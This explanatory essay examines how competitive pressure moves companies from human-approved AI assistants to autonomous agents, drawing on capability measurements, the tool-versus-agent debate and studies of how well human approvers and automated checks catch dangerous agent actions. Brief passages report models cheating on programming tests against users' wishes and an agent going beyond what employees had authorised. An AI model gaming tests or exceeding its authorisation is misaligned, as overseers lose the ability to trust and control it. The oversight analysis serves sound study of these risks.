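# Competitive pressure and the shift from AI assistants to autonomous agents

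## What is the difference between an AI assistant and an autonomous agent?

An AI assistant answers questions, drafts text or suggests a next step, and a person then takes the action. An AI agent takes actions itself, using tools such as a web browser, a company's payment system or a programmer's command line to pursue a goal over many steps. The same language model can serve in either role. It works as an assistant when it drafts an email for someone else to send, and as an agent when it is connected to the mailbox and instructed to clear the backlog.

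AI companies have increasingly focused on agents since about 2024. Many writers attribute this to competition, because having a person approve every step costs money and slows the work, so a firm that removes the person gains an advantage over one that doesn't. Others expect unreliable software, legal liability and slow organisations to hold the shift back, or think that people can choose its direction. Theorists were already debating in the 2010s whether "tool AI", which only reports the best action, could compete with "agent AI", which carries it out.

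There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. That definition is broad enough to include a chatbot that runs a single web search. The definition should also require pursuing a goal over many steps, because this makes supervision harder. A person can easily approve one search, but approving four hundred takes a lot of work.

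### One refund, with the person in three places

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that her $60 kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. An AI assistant reads the message, finds the order and drafts a reply that recommends a refund. A clerk reads the draft, opens the payment system and sends the money.

Suppose the software now has access to the payment system. With a human in the loop, the agent finds the order, checks the returns policy, prepares the payment and stops at a permission prompt, a request for the clerk to approve that one action. No money moves until she approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent pays without waiting, while the clerk watches the refunds on a screen and can stop the agent or step in on a case that looks odd. With the human out of the loop, the agent pays and nobody approves or watches. The human is still out of the loop even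 if an accountant discovers excess refunds in an audit at the end of the month.

Companies were arguing over these arrangements in customer service by February 2024, when Axios' *Generative AI's next act* reported that the software company Salesforce described its products as "copilots" that kept a human in the loop. Its ethics chief, Paula Goldman, was already moving to the phrase "human at the helm", which meant that a person might not need to read each of several hundred similar emails written by an AI system. The number of emails prompts this shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

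The middle position, with a human on the loop, is hard to pin down. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) ranks the ways programmers work with agents on six levels. These range from software that only suggests, through approval of each consequential action, to "management by exception", where a managing agent assigns work to other agents and calls a person when something fails. He suggests that anyone granting more autonomy ask how quickly they would notice that the agent was wrong, how cleanly they could undo what it did, and what would prove it right. In the kettle example, if the shop holds each payment for an hour, the clerk at her screen can prevent a mistake. If the money leaves at once, she can only see mistakes after they happen, so the shop has a human on the loop in name only.

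### What an agent can do and what it may do

Capability is how much an agent can do, while granted autonomy is how much it is allowed to do unsupervised. Granted autonomy can lag behind capability or exceed it. The shop's agent might get 99 refunds in 100 right and still need approval for each one because the owner never changed the setting. Or the owner might turn off the approval prompts in the first week for an agent that gets one refund in five wrong.

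Anthropic tried to measure the gap in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which by default required the user's approval for each action. The researchers timed every turn, from when the agent started work to when it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jump when a new model came out. If better models were the whole cause, there should have been jumps, so Anthropic concluded that the models could already handle more than users let them do, and called this a "deployment overhang". The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. It is based on the longest one in a thousand turns in a single product, those turns shortened again after mid-January, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells the agent.

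Competition affects both an AI system's capability and the autonomy its vendor grants it, but at different speeds. A vendor can grant more autonomy in an afternoon just by changing a default setting, while a developer needs research, computing power and months of work to raise capability.

### METR's time horizon

The most quoted measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do a collection of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It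 runs the model six times on each task. Then it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the time *t* that the task takes a person:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\ln t$$

Each model has its own fitted values of *a* and *b*. At a success rate of 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $e^{a/b}$. At 80%, the left side is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of $4^{1/b}$. If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours.

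The number measures difficulty, though people often take it for the time an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in 2023, GPT-5 about three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. By then METR was running short of tasks that were too hard for the models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours and declined to take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR later marked every measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

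Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using tasks that take people far longer. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is a little longer than the 89 days METR (2026) gave in January for the period since 2024. Growth is still clearly faster than it was from 2019 to 2025, when Cotra puts it at a little less than two doublings a year.

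The doubling time deserves more trust than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. When METR revised its estimates in January, the one for GPT-5 rose by 55% because the set of tasks changed, even though the model was the same.

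The same proportional increase in the length of task an AI can handle doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight line, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

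### Why half the time is not delegation

Delegating a task means handing it over without checking the work. A week-long horizon at 50% doesn't justify that, because the model fails about half of week-long tasks and the person who assigned them doesn't know which. The failures aren't random, though. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to METR's first measurement of GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. A manager could delegate the reliable third, but to identify those tasks she would have to check the model's work on each one many times. Succeeding every time is also a harder test than succeeding once. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis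 correctly on all five attempts.

Benchmark tasks are also more clearly defined than real jobs. METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer with no background could do them and a program can score the result. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses limits that METR's researchers had already listed: no task involves dealing with other agents, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. The kettle refund involves another agent, the customer, who may be lying, and a mistake has a penalty because the money doesn't come back.

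In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of its researchers' actual tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix, so a quick glance at the output is not enough to check it.

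In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Naam used OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to estimate the longest task an agent can complete 80% of the time. After an adjustment in the agents' favour, he got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long people new to the task take, and an insider may be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten to account for this, the projections are still three or four times too long.

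Tests on other kinds of work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do as part of their jobs, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

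An agent that succeeds half the time can still be well worth using. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, at list prices. When a test catches a bad attempt within seconds, little is lost and the researcher runs the agent again. This is a reason to use agents under supervision, but it applies to unsupervised use only where errors do little harm and are found quickly.

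### Where competition acts, and what would count against the claim

Competition can affect how closely people supervise AI agents. Among firms that use agents, a shop faces pressure on its prices and loses customers when a rival can refund a kettle in a minute for pennies. Clay Bavor, co-founder of the customer-service company Sierra, told Axios that software which assists human staff makes them 10 to 20% more efficient, while a full agent handles 70% of cases alone. Bavor sells such agents, but a shop owner who believes him will not want to be the last to adopt one. Vendors also compete for the shop's business. Sierra charges only for cases that its system fully resolves, so it earns nothing when a case goes to a person.

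AI developers also use agents in their own research to build better models sooner. METR's study of Anthropic, as described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. Competitive pressure also arises between parties that deal with each other's agents, a future Axios summed up as "my bot will talk to your bot". If customers use agents to file thousands of refund claims, a shop that reads each one by hand will fall behind even if no other shop has automated.

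The disputed claim is that competition reduces supervision faster than reliability justifies. Testing it requires a standard for "justifies." Let *e* be the share of cases an agent gets wrong, *s* the share of those errors a supervisor would catch in time, *L* the average loss from an uncaught error, whoever bears it, and *c* the cost of supervising one case. Removing the supervisor saves *c* per case and adds an expected loss of *e* × *s* × *L*, so reliability justifies the removal when that loss is smaller than *c*. Suppose a clerk's check costs $1 and catches half the agent's errors, and a wrong refund costs $60. The break-even error rate is then one in thirty. If the agent errs in one case in ten, removing the clerk saves the shop $1 per case but adds $3 in expected losses.

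A firm that bore all those losses itself would be foolish to do this and would lose out to competitors. The claim therefore depends on losses that fall on customers or other outsiders, or that arrive long after the firm has booked the savings. If the claim is right, firms under strong competitive pressure will supervise less than sheltered firms doing the same work with equally reliable agents, and uncaught losses per case will rise as supervision falls. It would count against the claim if supervision fell in line with measured error rates regardless of what rivals did, or if firms under pressure put people back once errors mounted. A fall in supervision proves nothing by itself, since a clerk who approves everything unread has an *s* near zero, and removing her causes almost no extra losses. Anthropic's overhang, if it is real, also counts against the claim, because it means that Claude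 Code's users were granting less autonomy than the models could handle. But those users were overwhelmingly writing software, where the person who grants the autonomy usually has to fix what breaks.

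## Why did some theorists expect agents to displace tools?

The claim that competition favours agents began as a reply to a safety proposal. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was weighing whether donors should support the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that warned about superhuman AI. Its staff feared that a powerful AI system with a goal would pursue it at people's expense. Karnofsky debated this fear with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the institute's side, in a phone call and a month of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could work out the consequences of each possible action couldn't just report them.

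Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described two programs that both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. The tool then shows a person what *A* is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well, while the agent carries out *A*. A programmer can choose the tool's second step wherever she can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky thought this separation was possible in nearly all modern software.

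Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because it gains nothing when the driver obeys. He expected advanced AI to work this way by default. He also allowed that, over time, a tool could have a short list of safe actions for gathering data, such as running a web search, and its developers could drop human review of a step once experience showed that the step worked as intended.

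### How little separates a report from an action

Tallinn pointed out in his emails that a programmer who can swap "execute" for "report" can also swap it back. Anyone could connect a tool to a trivial "master program" that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries out the answer. Karnofsky conceded this was probably easy but doubted people would want to do it. He wrote that hooking up Google Maps to drive your car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person."

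Engineers were already trying to build agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, observed that AI programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in route planners. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) also disputed the claim that most software advises people. A computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate its memory, and a car doesn't ask before it changes the fuel mix. Far more programs act without consulting people than consult them, because human advice is usually not worth the trouble of asking, but people tend to notice only the ones that ask. His examples are mostly of decisions that engineers understand thoroughly and where a single error does little harm, so they are weaker evidence about decisions such as refunds or medical treatment.

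Yudkowsky also doubted that reporting a plan to a human would be easy. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a search through billions of positions. If an AI system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can confirm unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. A person who approves such a plan has to trust the system, so her approval adds little protection.

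Tallinn came closest to the modern argument about competition. He wrote that if several groups ran rival tools, each would be under enormous strategic pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought it hardly mattered, since he expected the first reckless group with such a system to win outright. In 2012 he answered a similar objection about a "race for power" by saying that anyone who released an agent to get ahead would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop such people. Neither man dwelt on the ordinary case, in which a shop lets software pay refunds because a competing shop does. Security measures against reckless people would not prevent this, because neither shop is reckless by the standards of its trade.

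### Gwern's economic argument

The fullest reply to Karnofsky is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first written before large language models and revised since. Gwern, a pseudonymous American writer, argues that agents will beat tools because they are worth more to their users and will be more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument is that people want results more than advice. A driver wants to reach her destination, and directions are a substitute for that. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about a share price that will be out of date in microseconds. Keeping a person involved also slows the process down, and by Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, her share of the time limits how much better software can help. Gwern finds the same shift toward agents in chess, share trading and drone warfare. He concludes that users will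 prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse than tools. He writes that "the pressure will always be there," though he grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk that many copies fail together may slow or even stop adoption.

One of Gwern's examples is YouTube, which once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts to a score of their results. According to the lead researcher, this was the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, because the new system could lead users towards a different state instead of offering what they already knew. YouTube gained from the change, but its users may not have. Gwern's claim that agents are what users want is safest when the person who pays for the agent is also the person it acts on.

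Gwern applies the same reasoning to Google Maps. Google collects data on where drivers go, constantly runs experiments on the display and earns money from traffic and advertising. So many drivers follow the directions that the directions change the traffic. In his view, Google's engineers designed a tool, but it has drifted into being an agent with a hidden objective. It is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because each driver does the steering. The example shows that human approval of each action doesn't mean anyone has approved the combined effect.

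### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. Call a rule that determines what a system does next, given everything it has seen so far, a policy. A tool's policies only ever produce messages. An agent can produce messages too, so every policy open to the tool is open to the agent, which has others besides. The best item in a larger collection can't be worse than the best item in a smaller one that it contains. If *T* is the set of tool policies, *A* the set of agent policies, and *V* the value of a policy to its user, then

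$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi) \quad \text{because } T \subseteq A$$

Where acting doesn't help, the best agent simply talks, and the two sides are equal. Where acting helps, the agent wins.

The logic is sound, but the inequality compares the best possible policies, which training rarely finds. Gwern therefore adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act. A larger set of policies usually takes more data to search, and with too little data, training can produce a bad agent where it would have produced a decent tool. He admits that agents are harder to build, can take much more computation to train, and may need more or less data. But he claims that they outperform tools in the long run, and that the gap probably grows with more computing power and larger data sets.

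Gwern's other condition is that the agent's time horizon must be long enough for the benefits of learning to exceed the losses from its early mistakes. Suppose an agent for the shop with the cracked kettle wrongly pays 200 refunds of $60 before it learns which claims to doubt, and from then on saves the $1 per case that the shop would have spent on a clerk's check. A shop with 10,000 cases a month recovers the $12,000 in about five weeks, while a shop with 50 cases a month needs 20 years. The small shop can still benefit if it buys an agent from a vendor that has already made its mistakes elsewhere, so the condition affects who builds agents more than who uses them.

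Gwern also assumes, without saying so, that the option to act costs nothing when the agent doesn't use it. An agent with access to the payment system is a target for fraudsters even if it has never paid anyone, and the shop must secure it, audit it and perhaps insure it. A tool without that access can't send money, even if someone tricks it. An agent that never uses its access is therefore worth less than a tool without access, so the fact that an agent can follow all the same policies as a tool doesn't show that it is worth at least as much.

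The superset argument also leaves out the clerk, who carries out the tool's recommendations in Karnofsky's scheme. The real comparison is between an agent and a tool with a person, and neither can do everything the other can. The clerk can phone the customer or recognise a serial complainer, while the agent can handle ten thousand cases overnight. Which does better depends on speed, cost and error rates, which the superset argument doesn't address.

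### Does choosing make a system smarter?

In the more original half of the essay, Gwern argues that a system that chooses what to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to run next should learn more from the same effort than one that receives a fixed pile of data. For example, a system might have to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 above which every item is defective. Locating it to within a thousandth from random examples takes on the order of a thousand of them. A system that picks its own examples can test the midpoint, discard half the scale and repeat, finding the point in about ten tests.

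Gwern finds choices of this kind at every level. Modern networks select which parts of an input deserve attention, and developers use learning algorithms to pick training examples and design other networks. His best example is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the world's leading Go players. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves of human players, which made it a strong tool. Then it played against itself, reached positions that had never occurred in human games, and improved from professional to superhuman strength. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from them has no examples of how to recover from those mistakes.

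Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, answered Gwern in 2023. He accepted that people would build useful agents and did not insist that a human approve every action, but he argued that an agent's intelligence would come mostly from prediction. A system that learns by acting has to wait for the result each time, so nobody can give it the trillions of training steps that a language model gets from predicting the next word of existing text. Barak estimated that prediction had taken 99.9% of the computation used to train a chatbot such as GPT-3.5. He called the trained predictor an "intelligence forklift", to which developers attach a light adapter that makes it a chatbot or an agent. On this view, tools and agents specialise, and both rely on the predictor, which is itself a tool.

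The reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 tested the two views, since their developers added reinforcement learning to finished predictors. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave the clearest account. The company's researchers took a model trained on static text and rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics, programming and similar subjects, without showing it worked examples. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 models took about 5% as many processor hours as training the underlying predictor. Barak was right that most of the computation went into prediction, but reinforcement learning made most of the difference between failing the contest and doing well in it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a similar jump, from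 12% for GPT-4o to 74% for its reasoning model o1, but without enough detail to separate the causes.

It is harder to say whether the added layer contained new intelligence. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The models solved more problems on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the original versions caught up and often solved more. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught those models to produce, on the first try, reasoning that they could already produce occasionally. This supports Barak's view of the source of intelligence, at least for the modest training runs that outside researchers can study. It also supports Gwern's view of competition, because a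 shop can't make a hundred attempts at each refund.

Barak's 99.9% figure is also out of date. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said that it had trained its Grok 4 model with reinforcement learning at the same scale as the original training. Nobody outside the large developers can check whether runs that large take a model beyond what the predictor could already do, as self-play did for AlphaGo.

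Tools in the everyday sense have helped as well. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7% on the 2025 AIME without tools and 99.5% when it could write and run Python code. The size of the gain means little, because the test has only 30 problems and both scores are near the ceiling. But running code plainly helps, because the model can calculate a result instead of guessing it. The models that METR tests also run commands. Larger predictors, reinforcement learning and better use of tools have all lengthened these models' time horizons, but the time horizons don't show how much each contributed.

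None of this required a system to act in the world without approval. A model that chooses its own line of reasoning, runs code in a sealed environment and then gives a person the answer is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Gwern denies that there is a sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and he may be right in principle, but a shop can still clearly separate reading an order from sending money. The evidence since 2024 supports his claim that systems perform better when they choose their own steps, which explains why developers train them that way. It justifies removing the clerk's approval only where waiting for it would interrupt those steps, as it would for a programming agent that needs to run its tests two hundred times in an afternoon.

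Karnofsky came to recognise that agents might also displace tools indirectly, by being easier to build. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written in 2016, he explained that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw potential in tools but thought it more likely than before that the approach would prove infeasible. The first general-purpose systems to reach the public were instead text predictors, which fit his original picture of AI as a tool fairly well. But once developers train a predictor to work through long tasks, they have done most of the work of building an agent.

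### Drexler's services and Bengio's scientist

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, instead expected general capability to arrive as a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service would be to develop new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system that pursued its own goals. Gwern reads him as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Companies do tend to buy software that does a specified job they can test.

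The market of 2026 partly fits Drexler's forecast. Vendors sell agents for bounded jobs such as customer service, as he expected, but most of these agents run on the same few general models. Limiting an agent to a bounded job also doesn't ensure that a person checks its work. An agent that pays one refund and stops is a service in Drexler's sense even if nobody reviews the payment. His model bears on whether AI systems will develop sprawling goals, but not on whether competition will remove the people who check them.

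Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, accepts that the market favours agents but proposes building something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) outlines a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities attached. Developers would train the system to explain the world, without rewarding it for changing the world. Scientists could consult it, and it could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's planned action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

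The guardrail in Bengio's design is the part most relevant to competition, because a firm could use it without giving up its agents. It also runs at the speed of software, which avoids the delay of human approval, so it would compete with human approvers more than with agents. Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI can match the strongest agents in judgement, and a guardrail that understands less than the system it guards will miss the subtler harms. Gwern's argument about intelligence implies such a gap, though it could be small if Barak is right about the source of intelligence.

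### Could a tool make itself an agent?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, gave another reason to expect agents in *Tools want to become agents*. He imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its owner has. Those resources include the AI system itself, which may be the most capable thing the owner possesses. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the tool, the better this plan looks. The plan could also be less direct, such as copying the software into another design, or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

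Commenters objected that Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool instructed to make one suggestion and stop will stop. The reply was that the one suggestion could still be to turn the tool into an agent. Armstrong's argument depends on how the tool scores its plans. Handing over control carries no penalty if the score counts only success and cost, but the plan becomes much less attractive if the score counts the owner's ability to change her mind. The argument wasn't based on a real system, and the discussion left open how far a toy example applies in practice.

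A person would still have to accept the plan. Armstrong expected the machine's intelligence to win that acceptance, but in the economic argument the commercial benefit is enough. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI assistant how to cut the cost of refunds. The cheapest workable answer may well be to connect the assistant to the payment system, and a salesman for customer-service agents would tell her the same, so the assistant would not need to deceive her. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 LessWrong post, credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in generative AI but argued that Gwern was winning, because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could for the money. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also gives a commercial reason for the shift: users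 wanted agents and investors were excited about them. It adds that training for effectiveness itself makes AI systems behave more like agents, and cites models that cheated on programming tests against their users' wishes. Such cheating is evidence that a system can pursue a score in ways nobody intended, though so far it has been people who decided to connect such systems to payment accounts.

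## What does a human supervisor cost, and what does the supervisor catch?

When a shop has a clerk approve every refund, it pays her for the time she spends reading, and each refund is delayed until she gets to it. The delay matters more as software improves, because a faster model doesn't shorten it.

### How waiting limits speed

The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out the limit in 1967, when he asked how much a computer gains from extra processors if part of its program can't be split among them. Let *h* be the share of a job's elapsed time that people account for, and suppose the software that does the rest becomes *k* times faster. The job then takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k* of its old time, so the speed-up *S* is

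$$S = \frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{k}} < \frac{1}{h}$$

As *k* grows, the time taken by the software shrinks towards zero while the time taken by people stays the same. If clerks account for half the time a refund takes, no improvement in the software can make refunds more than twice as fast.

The remaining human workers also look more expensive as automation proceeds. Suppose a job has ten one-hour steps, and software can do any of them almost instantly. Automating the first step cuts the job from ten hours to nine, an 11% gain in speed. Automating the ninth cuts it from two hours to one, which doubles the speed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that holding back on automation costs a company more with each step it automates, especially when rivals expect an early lead to last.

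Pistillo and colleagues of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, cite Anthropic's finding that Claude spends about 80% of the time in Anthropic staff's sessions waiting for human input. At that share, even an infinitely fast model would finish a session only 1.25 times as fast. Removing all the waits without changing the model would make the session up to five times as fast, because only the 20% of the time Claude spends working would remain.

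A fivefold speedup is the upper limit, and the real gain is probably much smaller. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* notes that the 80% covers interactive sessions, in which a person and Claude take turns, so it leaves out agents that already run unattended. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* lists instructions, decisions and feedback as well as approvals among the things sessions wait for, and removing the supervisor ends only the wait for approvals. If approvals made up half the waiting, removing them would cut a session to 60% of its old time, making it 1.67 times as fast.

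An idle session also matters little if its owner is busy with another one. By August 2026 the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today, so many employees must have been running several at once. The fivefold gain is in how soon one job finishes, which matters a great deal to a customer waiting for a refund but much less to a programmer with six jobs under way, who is limited mainly by her own attention.

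The one measured gain is modest. Claude Code has a mode in which software, instead of the user, approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the mode's users at business customers produce about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to review. Even that may overstate the effect, since the keenest programmers were probably the first to switch. The pull requests also still have to wait for someone to read them.

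Amdahl's reasoning applies to whole economies too. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic cut its estimate of AI's contribution to annual productivity growth from 1.0–1.2 percentage points to 0.6–0.8 after accounting for the tasks that AI can't speed up.

### The work of reading

Dropping approvals moves the checking to the end of the job, where the agent's output piles up. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reports Anthropic's estimate that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take some teams more than half the working week. Employees told the company that checking results and coordinating the work were becoming serious limits on using more agents. iXBT also cautions that the agents' hours are running time, which doesn't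 prove they did useful work.

The number of code changes each Anthropic engineer added to the company's shared code rose 5.1-fold between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, according to TechRadar. Unless the changes got smaller, a team that reads every line now needs about five times as long. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring.

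*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who used agents at work. The developers set limits before an agent started, agreed a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed what it produced. They found the agent's code hard to review, and some took a shortcut by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is sound if somebody wrote the tests independently, but if the agent wrote them too, passing shows only that the code matches the agent's interpretation of the task.

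The three researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient oversight and accept that it will be imperfect. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all regularly relied on agents by choice, so they were more comfortable with agents than most people. They were also better equipped to spot an agent's mistakes than the average office worker, who may find oversight even harder.

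### What 1,053 testers caught

Human approval protects people only if the reviewer would sometimes refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would accept 99.99% of prompts if one action in 10,000 were harmful. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions, but people may also reject a plan as a matter of taste.

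Many users had stopped reviewing some actions, so for them software would not be replacing careful human review. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands or had switched the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

To measure what people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers were watching. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI model that judges an action before it runs,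 blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check performed equally well throughout. The check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that the check missed, so 110 got past both. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the check's, they should have caught about 16. The shortfall suggests that whatever made those commands hard for the software to catch also made them hard for people.

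Anthropic sells the product, ran the study, and published the results in the post that announced automated approval as the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk, so they had less reason to look twice than a programmer who knows that a folder holds her customers' records. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for an attentive project owner, and possibly a fair one for a contractor late in the day. The decline from 17% to 5% is more convincing, because the testers had as little at stake at the start of a session as at the end.

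The comparison depends on whose judgement the software replaces. In March, in an earlier test, Anthropic ran the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised, and the check missed 17% of them. Anthropic had found some of these cases because the employee refused the action, so people had caught things that the software sometimes let through. The company called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

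Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those in which people approved the actions and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen for themselves which method to use, so some of the gap may come from differences between them. The result agrees in direction with the experiment, and it comes from people working on their own projects.

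### When a review pays for itself

By the rule from the refund example, a review pays when the chance of harm (*e*), times the share of harmful actions caught (*s*), times the loss (*L*), exceeds the cost of the review (*c*). Solving for the loss gives

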